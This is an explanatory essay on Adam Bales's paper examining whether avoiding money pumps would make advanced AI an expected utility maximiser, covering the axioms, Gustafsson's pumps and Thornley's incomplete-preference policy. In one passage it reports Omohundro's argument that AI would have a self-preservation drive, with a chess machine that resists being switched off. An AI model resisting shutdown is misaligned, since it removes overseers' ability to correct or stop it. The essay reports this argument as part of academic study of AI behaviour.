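# Adam Bales on whether avoiding exploitation would make AI an expected utility maximiser

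## The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome of an act a utility, which is a number for how desirable the outcome is. It multiplies each utility by how likely it thinks the outcome is, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total. Since the late 2000s, some writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will end up behaving this way, whatever its designers intended, because otherwise it would be open to trades that drain its resources. If they are right, people can predict something about how very capable AI systems will act before anyone builds them.

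The philosopher Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails. He wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, which issued it as a working paper. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published it online in August 2023, as the first paper from a special issue on AI safety, and later placed it in volume 182.

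Bales discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as cognitively capable as humans, though he also accepts systems roughly comparable to humans across creative, scientific, economic, political and military work. He calls the argument that AGI will maximise expected utility the EU argument, and he rejects all three of its premises. He argues that nobody has found the right kind of argument for one of the axioms it needs, that becoming immune to exploitation would probably do an AGI more harm than good, and that any behaviour fits some utility function. He still thinks a weaker claim is right, that the pressure to avoid exploitation pushes AGI some way towards expected utility maximisation.

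### Expected utility and its axioms

Bales starts from a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility (EU) theory makes two changes to this sum. Utilities replace pounds, because people care about things other than money. And credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, replace objective chances, because the agent usually doesn't know the chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

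EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s_a), summed over every state s in S

where S is the set of ways the world might be, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in state s, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. Someone who values each pound equally will take the coin bet. Someone who needs the £4 for the bus home might give losing it a utility of −20, get a total of −5, and decline. Both of them are maximising expected utility.

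Few agents do this arithmetic, so the theory needs a way to get from ordinary preferences to the formula. The route runs through prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Leaving the umbrella at home might be a prospect with a 0.2 probability of staying dry and 0.8 of getting wet. Write A ≻ B when an agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bales uses four axioms:

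- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Offered a week in Rome or a week in Oslo, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Anyone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. If A is £10, B is £5 and C is a broken leg, then some risk of a broken leg is small enough to run for the extra £5, and some risk is too big.
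- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple to a coin flip for a banana.

A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Bales considers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The utility numbers mean little on their own, since doubling them all or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same.

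However, the theorem is only a conditional, and it gives no reason to expect that any real agent, human or machine, satisfies the axioms. The threat of exploitation is supposed to provide that reason.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a job offer in 1955. A dean has three contracts to offer a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays enough more than A to outweigh the difference in prestige, so the candidate prefers C to A. These preferences are cyclic (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A), which violates Transitivity.

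The candidate starts with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available for a payment, and the candidate gives him $20 to swap. The dean then offers B in place of C for another $20, and A in place of B for $20 more. The candidate accepts both offers and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean is already suggesting C again.

Each trade looked good to the candidate as a choice between two contracts. The loss comes entirely from the combination of the three preferences, not from any lie or luck on the dean's part. Bales calls an agent exploitable when the structure of its preferences opens it to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The size of the bribe doesn't matter much. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. The candidate ends up with the original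 contract A but less money, which he calls a souring of A and writes as A−. He traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the term "money pump" to 1965.

Dutch books are closely related to money pumps, and writers on AI often mention the two together. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 that a statement is true and also 0.51 that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If a bookie sells them both tickets, exactly one pays out, so they have spent $1.02 to receive $1. More generally, betting odds that break the laws of probability always allow some set of bets with a guaranteed loss, a theorem the encyclopedia covers in its main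 entry on the subject. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that odds that obey those laws allow no such set, given suitable limits on the bets.

Bales's version of the argument uses only money pumps, which constrain preferences among prospects whose probabilities are already given, and not Dutch books, which constrain credences. He takes it for granted that an AGI has credences, and concedes in a note that this is "a substantial assumption that could be challenged".

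### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Philosophers like Gustafsson use money pumps to argue about what is rational, but Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher at the company Self-Aware Systems, used them to predict what machines would do. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) admitted that it is hard to show that an AI with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much more persuasive to show what a system loses by disobeying them. He therefore recast the axioms as "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up resources for no benefit by its own standards. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles.

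Omohundro also told a story about a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection removes only the vulnerabilities that come up, and the bird's ancestors had never met a shiny bumper. A self-improving AI, Omohundro argued, would look for all of its vulnerabilities, including ones that no competitor had yet found, and would have an incentive to remove them. Systems built from neural networks, theorem provers or evolutionary algorithms would therefore all converge on the same rational economic agent.

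From there, Omohundro drew conclusions that worried people. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) derived four "drives" that such systems would share: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. For example, a machine that cares only about winning chess games would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off.

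In a talk the following March, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) said that an AI examining its own structure will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Much of Bales's case against the argument falls under that qualification. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that, although the theorem shows that agents who aren't maximisers are exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that anything will drive an AI to become a maximiser.

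In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 page for the explanatory website Arbital, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky retells Omohundro's example with three $50 taxi rides around the San Francisco Bay, which leave the passenger back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. He gives a broader account than Omohundro of what could eliminate this waste. An AI might notice it and change itself, but its programmers might also notice, or a training process might reward the system for doing better. On this account, any optimisation that is strong and general enough should tend to remove such plainly wasteful behaviour, whether or not the system ever rewrites its own code.

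Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so Yudkowsky limited his claim to incoherence that humans can see. He argued that an advanced agent would have enough computing power to remove any incoherence simple enough for people to predict in advance. He allowed that some mind designs might escape the argument, and that something better than expected utility theory might exist which humans haven't discovered. Bales acknowledges that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the EU argument.

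A second essay, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which Yudkowsky posted to LessWrong in 2019, extends the reasoning from certain outcomes to gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. These preferences together violate Independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip in front. Suppose someone with both preferences has a switch that is set to the $1 million option before the coin flip. They pay a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If the coin lands their way, they then face a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back, and have spent two cents to leave it where it started. Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not proofs, but "more like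 intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### The three premises

Bales wanted a version of all this that is precise enough to test. His has three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms there is an argument showing that someone could offer any agent who violates it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
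- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if maximising expected utility helps people make practically useful predictions about what it will do.

The conclusion needs only Exploitability, Avoidance and the representation theorem, and it goes like this:

1. Suppose an AGI violated one of the axioms.
2. By Exploitability, some series of trades would lead it to a guaranteed loss.
3. By Avoidance, no series of trades would do that to an AGI.
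4. So the AGI violates none of the axioms.
5. By the representation theorem, it acts as if maximising expected utility.

This argument is valid, but it fails if its premises are weakened even slightly. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy all four axioms. If money pumps support only three of them, an AGI could be safe from money pumps, violate the fourth axiom and not be an expected utility maximiser. The argument also needs AGI never to be exploitable. If AGI will only rarely be exploitable, it follows at best that AGI will rarely violate the axioms, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that mostly satisfies them.

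The support for Avoidance comes from how people are likely to build AGI. Developers will put enormous effort into making these systems competent, and being exploitable would presumably make them less so. Bales relies on this rather than on Omohundro's suggestion that an AI would edit its own code, because he finds it unclear whether AGIs would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

Bales adds informativeness, which plays no part in the five steps, because an accurate model that predicts nothing would be of little use. Omohundro thought his model was predictive, and he told his audience that they could forecast what a rational agent will do by looking for the actions that most increase its expected utility. That advice only helps someone who already knows a fair amount about the agent's utility function.

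### "As if", and what counts as a preference

In setting up the argument, Bales claims only that AGI will act *as if* it maximised expected utility, not that it stores a utility function or computes any sums. Yudkowsky's 2019 essay has a good illustration in Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If no reshuffling of the money would save more lives, then (leaving aside options too large for his budget) an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, that fits all his decisions. Robert may never have thought of such a number, and might be appalled by it. Bales is content with the weaker claim because this doesn't matter for prediction.

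The other choice concerns the word "preference". Bales writes A ≽ B to describe how the agent would be disposed to choose between A and B. He uses this definition because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, not because he endorses behaviourism about minds. Later in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson instead describes a preference as a disposition to form a psychologically real ranking of the options when comparing them. He also asks whether the candidate in the dean's office is irrational, whereas Bales asks whether any AI systems will be like that candidate. Bales grants that results about rationality might not carry over to his question, but he finds it plausible that the relevant ones do.

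The difference matters most for Completeness. A person can consider two careers and have no ranking of them, not even a tie. But when a system has to pick one of two options, a single pick looks the same whether the system preferred that option, was indifferent, or had no ranking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump for Completeness works against AGI. Bales suspects that one does work for his purposes, because he wants only to model an AGI's behaviour, whereas Thornley is asking whether the AGI will really decide by maximising expected utility.

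## What formal arguments show about each axiom

Bales rejects Exploitability because nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. He relies here on Gustafsson, who gives money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but for Continuity offers only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument". The missing pump is enough to refute the premise as Bales states it. Whether a similar premise could replace it depends on how good the other three pumps are, and the one for Completeness is the most disputed.

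### Transitivity

The dean's scheme only works on a candidate who takes each offer as it comes. Suppose instead that the candidate knows about all three offers beforehand and reasons backwards from the last one. They see that they would pay to swap B for A at the end, so accepting B in the middle would leave them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they swap A for C, decline the other offers, and end up with a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

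Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the simple pump. He replaces it with the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for money at the start. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean moves down this list each time they refuse:

1. Pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The candidate would accept the last offer, since they prefer C to A. That makes the middle offer a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20, and they pay the $20. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept A without paying. This time the candidate pays because they look ahead. Gustafsson has a longer version in which they pay more than $1,000,000.

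Earlier money pumps also worked against agents with foresight, but they assumed that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using problems that end as soon as the agent makes the choice backward reasoning recommends, as this one does when the agent pays the $20.

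The candidate could still avoid exploitation by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping that resolution. Gustafsson objects that it would then choose A over C at the last offer despite preferring C, which he considers irrational. This objection doesn't settle much about machines, since someone could presumably build one that keeps its resolutions whether or not doing so is rational. But for Bales a preference is just a disposition to choose, and an agent that reliably turns down C for A at that point doesn't obviously have the cyclic preferences that made it exploitable.

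Preferences can also violate Transitivity without forming a cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell one from three and prefers three. If they judge the coffee only by taste, they are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. Gustafsson adds small charges to turn this into a cycle. Suppose the drinker would rather save a penny whenever they are otherwise indifferent, and values the sweeter taste at more than 2p. Then they prefer three lumps for 2p to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for 1p, and two lumps for 1p to three lumps for 2p. Because these preferences form a cycle, the Upfront Money Pump works on this drinker too.

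### Independence

Foresight would also have protected the gambler in Yudkowsky's 2019 essay, who paid two pennies to move a switch back and forth. They wouldn't have made the first move if they had known that they would pay to undo it.

Gustafsson's pump for Independence handles this in much the same way as before. The same gambler starts with the $5 million option, before the coin flip. They know that if the coin lands their way, an exploiter will offer them a certain $1 million in place of their 90% chance of $5 million, and that they will accept. But that trade would turn their 45% chance of $5 million into a 50% chance of $1 million, which they like less. So before the flip, they pay the exploiter a penny not to offer it. They could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing both this deal and the later trade.

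This pump works only against an outright reversal of preference. Independence, as Bales states it, also rules out preferring A to B but being indifferent between the two once each comes with the same chance of C. Gustafsson needs stronger assumptions, including Transitivity and Completeness, to cover that case.

### Continuity and very small risks

Gustafsson's example of a Continuity violation is someone who prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), and one candy bar to sudden death (C), but who won't accept any risk of death for the extra bar. Bales works through what an exploiter could do with such an agent.

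1. A ≻ B ≻ C. This is the agent's ranking.
2. B ≻ pA + (1−p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The agent always prefers the safe middle option, however small the risk of C.
3. A ≻ A− ≻ B, for some slightly soured version of A. Like Gustafsson, Bales assumes that the agent would give up a little to get A rather than B. (This is a different assumption from the Continuity axiom, so the argument isn't circular.)
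4. A− ≻ pA + (1−p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from steps 2 and 3 by Transitivity.

An agent that holds a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C will pay a penny to get A for certain, which leaves it with A− (A minus a penny). It will also pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of C, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk above zero.

An expected utility maximiser stops paying a penny to avoid C once the risk of C is small enough. Suppose that C is a million times worse for it than losing a penny, so that A has a utility of 0, A minus a penny has −1, and C has −1,000,000. At a 0.1% risk of C, it expects to lose 1,000 units if it keeps its penny and 1 unit if it pays, so it pays. At a risk of one in a million, the two choices have equal expected utility. At one in ten million, it expects to lose only 0.1 units by keeping its penny, so it doesn't pay.

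Still, the agent that always pays avoids C in return. Paying leaves it worse off only if C would not have happened anyway, and it had no way of knowing that. By contrast, a candidate in the dean's office who pays $20 ends up worse off than if they had refused every offer, whatever happens. Bales therefore calls the agent that pays to avoid C quasi-exploitable rather than exploitable.

Gustafsson still thinks such an agent is irrational. He proposes a Principle of Limit Unexploitability, under which a rational agent never pays an exploiter a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the ordinary rule against paying for what one could keep for free, but still finds it compelling. Someone might reply that the gap in value between A and C could be infinite. Gustafsson answers that the agent should then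 pay any finite sum for any improvement in the odds, however small, and that this seems fanatical.

Bales sees no strong reason to think that an AGI would avoid quasi-exploitation. He imagines an AGI that promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't necessarily make it easy to rob. If a stranger promised infinite value in return for £100, the AGI would have to consider whether giving £100 to a possible liar was the best way to pursue infinite value, and it probably isn't. Bales is therefore sceptical of repairing the expected utility argument by claiming that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation as well as exploitation.

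Bales also considers dropping Continuity altogether, which would remove the need to justify it. Mathematicians have had models of choice without Continuity since the 1950s. Roughly, these models give each outcome a list of utilities instead of a single number, and later entries matter only when the earlier ones tie, so staying alive can take priority over any number of candy bars. Bales worries that such a model allows so much that it might not help predict what an AGI will do.

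He is more positive about keeping Continuity as a simplifying assumption and using money pumps only for the other three axioms. There is a good case for this, because the agent that always pays and the agent for which C is a million times worse than a lost penny make the same choices at risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For any finite list of such tests, some expected utility maximiser with a bad enough C would make the same choices as the agent that always pays. The assumption could still mislead people about choices that involve much smaller risks than any they have tested. It also abandons the original aim of deriving all of expected utility theory from the pressure to avoid exploitation.

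### Completeness

That repair still needs a money pump for Completeness, and Thornley (2023) argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that there isn't a good one. He says that writers on AI safety have for about fifteen years cited theorems supposedly showing that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser is open to needless losses, and that no such theorems exist. The usual representation theorems aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they only constrain credences. The Complete Class Theorem does connect avoiding needless losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

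In Thornley's example, an agent can have a Fabergé egg (A) or its long-lost wedding album (B), and it prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar (A−). It doesn't, so it has a preferential gap. Gustafsson uses the same insensitivity to distinguish gaps from indifference, because otherwise the distinction would have no practical consequences.

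Suppose the agent owns the egg. A trader offers it the album in exchange and, if it accepts, offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. The agent might accept both offers, since neither swap goes against its preferences, and end up with the same egg and a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to accept either offer. If it stops after one swap, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg, so, as Gustafsson notes, this is a poor way to exploit anyone.

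Thornley suggests a policy that removes even the possibility of loss. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

He also argues that the policy can never make an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose it turned down X earlier and now must choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. That goes against its preferences only if it also prefers Y to Z. But then it prefers X to Z as well, so both options are worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

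Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent again owns the egg, and the trader moves down this list each time it refuses:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album, and pay $1.

The pump relies on a precautionary rule that the agent shouldn't refuse an offer if refusing might leave it with something worse than the offer and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers. The agent might accept or refuse offer 4, since it has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending up with the album minus a dollar, so the agent would accept offer 3 and take the album. It might accept or refuse offer 2, since it has a gap between the album and the egg minus $2. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, and can't leave the agent with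 anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, when it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't pay. If it has turned down the album, it won't then take the album minus a dollar, and if it has refused to pay $1 for the egg, it won't pay $2, so it never faces the risks that the money pump depends on.

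Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He accepts that this policy would block the pump if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. He assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. By offer 4 the agent can no longer get the undiscounted album, so it would not be irrational to take the album minus a dollar.

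He may be right about rationality, but this doesn't help much with predicting how an AI will behave. An AI that reliably follows the policy keeps its egg and its dollar, whether or not it would be irrational to stop following it. Developers or a training process could eliminate exploitable behaviour as well with this policy as with complete preferences. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument on the question Bales is asking.

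### Replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments that whenever an agent doesn't rank two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. He thought that this, together with the Complete Class Theorem, was the coherence theorem that Thornley said didn't exist. But an agent with Thornley's policy does object to the swap that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something powerful that was incoherent but didn't suffer needless losses. He said that a rock avoids such losses only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and offered as his example an agent with preferences like the ones about the egg and the album. Neither seems to have persuaded the other.

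Other commenters raised a better objection, that such an agent's preferences look complete from the outside. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley partly agreed. He said that the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete once it had, for every pair of options it can't rank, turned down something better than one of the two. Depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen.

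Thornley thinks an observer can detect the gaps until then. Suppose observers know that the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. They offer it A or B, and it picks A. They then let it trade A for B, and it does, which suggests that it has no strict preference between them. Finally, they offer it A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if this one refuses, it has a gap. Accepting proves little, since an agent with a gap might accept too. The test works only if the observers already know something about what the agent wants.

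This bears on Bales's suspicion, stated without argument in his twelfth note, that a money pump for Completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour. But Thornley's conclusion is also about modelling, since he denies that money pumps give much reason to expect advanced AI to be "representable as expected-utility-maximizers". And if his test works, gaps in preferences show up in behaviour. Bales could answer that "the album, after refusing the egg" is a different outcome from "the album", so the agent has complete preferences over outcomes with histories attached. However, redescribing outcomes that freely can make any behaviour fit, which is Bales's own complaint against Informativeness. His fallback is that some mix of his three repairs could still work, with changes, if Completeness turned out to lack a money pump.

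Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives Thornley's idea a more rigorous basis. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, and picks any that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that if an agent with incomplete preferences plans ahead by this rule, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events decide which choices it will face.

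Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, a worry known as trammelling. Petersen argues that it doesn't if the agent knows what choices might lie ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose the water. Options the agent had never considered can make its preferences partly complete, but Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit to this. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just moves all of the trammelling to the first step. This objection has some force for someone trying to predict an AI, because once the agent has committed itself to a plan, a single complete ranking may fit everything it does afterwards, although nobody could have worked out which ranking from its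 preferences alone.

### What survives without Completeness

Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so if Completeness is dropped, money pumps support none of the four. This is true of the axioms in the form the representation theorem needs. But Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for weaker versions of Transitivity and Independence, and these arguments don't assume Completeness.

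| Condition | What it rules out | Does the argument need Completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Acyclicity | Any loop of preferences and ties that contains at least one strict preference | No |
| Transitivity | The same loops, and also gaps where the agent's other preferences imply a ranking | Yes |
| Independence, weakest form | Preferring A to B, but reversing this when both come with the same chance of C | No |
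| Independence, as in the theorem | The same reversals, and also ties or gaps in their place | Yes |
| Continuity | Refusing every risk of C, however small, or paying for any chance of A, however small | Yes, and it isn't a full money pump |

The candidate in the dean's office, the coffee drinker and Yudkowsky's gambler are all exploitable even without Completeness. An AI that avoided these pumps could have many gaps in its preferences, but no loops or outright reversals. Petersen cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that preferences satisfy Strong Acyclicity exactly when the gaps can be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking. There may be many such rankings, and the result doesn't guarantee that any of them would satisfy Independence or Continuity, as an expected utility maximiser's preferences must.

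## Whether costs and benefits favour an unexploitable AI

Even if money pumps supported all four axioms, the EU argument would need Avoidance, the premise that AGI will not be exploitable. Bales expects several sources of pressure towards competence, and so away from exploitability. Engineers will try to make each system more capable than the last. Companies will keep the systems that do well and drop the others. AI will also help build better AI, perhaps by generating training data or finding better training algorithms.

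Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, puts the same idea more simply, saying that a highly optimised AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards. Like Yudkowsky, she thinks that the AI or its makers might remove the incoherence, and she adds that coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones.

Bales agrees that this pressure would probably make an AGI less exploitable, but he doubts that it would make the AGI completely unexploitable, which the argument requires.

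### Boards, democracies and animals

Bales starts with institutions that face fierce competition and are exploitable anyway. Suppose a board of three is choosing a city for its head office.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cardiff | Leeds | Bristol |
| Bob | Leeds | Bristol | Cardiff |
| Carol | Bristol | Cardiff | Leeds |

Each director's ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers Leeds to Bristol (Alice and Bob), Bristol to Cardiff (Bob and Carol), and Cardiff to Leeds (Carol and Alice). A landlord who knew this could move the company from Leeds to Cardiff, then to Bristol, then back to Leeds, charging a small fee each time, because every move would win by two votes to one.

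Many boards still vote by majority. Bales infers that either the danger of exploitation is small in practice or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

These examples show that something exploitable can survive in a competitive world. However, voting gives shareholders or citizens a say, and they may well accept some inconsistency in return, whereas a single AI gets nothing comparable from cyclic preferences. Directors can also notice partway through the cycle that the landlord is exploiting them. The board is a better comparison for an AI made of several parts that vote on what to do, and the democracy for a series of models that a company keeps retraining.

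Bales also draws a comparison with animals. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that many animals fit the axioms better than people do, because simpler minds can follow them more easily. People respond to context and to what a choice symbolises, and they have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. If intelligence complicates preferences in this way, making an AI more intelligent could make it more exploitable. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

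Experiments on animals give this mixed support. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports that worms with only 302 neurons, offered two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions, made choices consistent with maximising a utility function. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a cycle in the same species' choices between pairs of attractive smells. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Full cycles made up about 3% of the 243 sets of three different stimuli that the researchers could classify.

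*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* found that monkeys complied with Continuity, but Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, found that monkeys violate Independence. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, found that mice chose consistently between drinks that differed only in volume or only in probability. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* reports that adding a decoy, an extra option clearly worse than one of the others, can change the choices of honeybees, dogs and even slime moulds. Slime moulds have no neurons, so a simple creature doesn't automatically have coherent preferences. People and animals may not differ greatly in coherence, since *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of Transitivity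 as relatively scarce in both.

Bales himself calls these arguments "handwavey". They are a reason not to assume that intelligence and coherence always rise together, but most of his case depends on costs and benefits.

### What immunity is worth

An AI can have exploitable preferences without ever losing anything to an exploiter. To run a money pump, someone has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. For example, if an AGI had exploitable preferences about some rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could exploit them.

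The possible loss may also be small. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecaster whose current probabilities differ from the ones it expects to have after learning more. If D is the largest difference for any event, the most a bettor can be certain of winning, given a limit on liability, is D/(1+D) of the forecaster's wealth. A difference of 1 percentage point limits the sure loss to about 1% of its wealth, and a difference of 10 points limits it to about 9%. Cyclic preferences can lead to larger losses than this kind of Dutch book, because the dean can always repeat the trades.

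Bales also points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom and still lose a great deal to other people. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, governments threaten force, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. None of these methods relies on a flaw in the structure of the victim's preferences, so someone who wanted to exploit an AGI and couldn't find a money pump would try another method.

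*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses Bales's argument as part of a broader case against treating expected utility theory as the standard for AI. It also cites work by the economists Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate the theory. If that protection extends to AI systems, the benefits of being immune to exploitation are even smaller.

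However, an agent can suffer losses without anyone trying to exploit it, as the passenger does in Yudkowsky's taxi example. Bales accepts that ordinary events can lead an agent round in circles like this, but he thinks this justifies removing only the weaknesses likely to come up naturally. Adversaries are a better argument for complete immunity, because they could look for any weakness.

Bales leaves open whether an adversary with access to an AGI's source code would be more dangerous. They probably would be, since they could run a private copy of the AGI and test offers until they found a series that exploited it. But they could also use the copy to find lies that the AGI would believe, and satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect it against those.

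### What immunity costs

The simplest cost is that developers who work on making an AGI unexploitable have less effort to spend on other improvements. Teaching the AGI more about finance, for example, would protect it from better-informed traders, which satisfying the axioms would not do. Bales concedes that this cost might disappear if developers had enough resources to improve everything at once. It is also small for any money pump that ordinary training would remove anyway.

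Computation is a harder problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture of agents as utility maximisers. An agent deciding which of 60 errands to run has 2^60 combinations to choose from, more than a billion billion. If the value of each errand doesn't depend on the others, the agent can consider them one at a time. If the errands affect each other's value in complicated ways, the problem can be NP-hard. Under a standard assumption in computer science, this means no method solves every case in a realistic time as the number of errands grows.

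An AGI that only had to act *as if* it had done the calculation would seem to face the same difficulty. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, respond to cognitive scientists who say that people don't need to calculate the best choice any more than birds need to know aerodynamics. They argue that the difficulty lies in getting from each situation to the right choice, so it remains whether the agent uses explicit sums, unconscious processes or a neural network. Evolution can't have worked out all the answers in advance, because there is no limit to the situations an agent might face. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that supposing evolution found a design for the mind that needs little computation only moves the difficulty to evolution, and the same presumably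 applies to training an AI.

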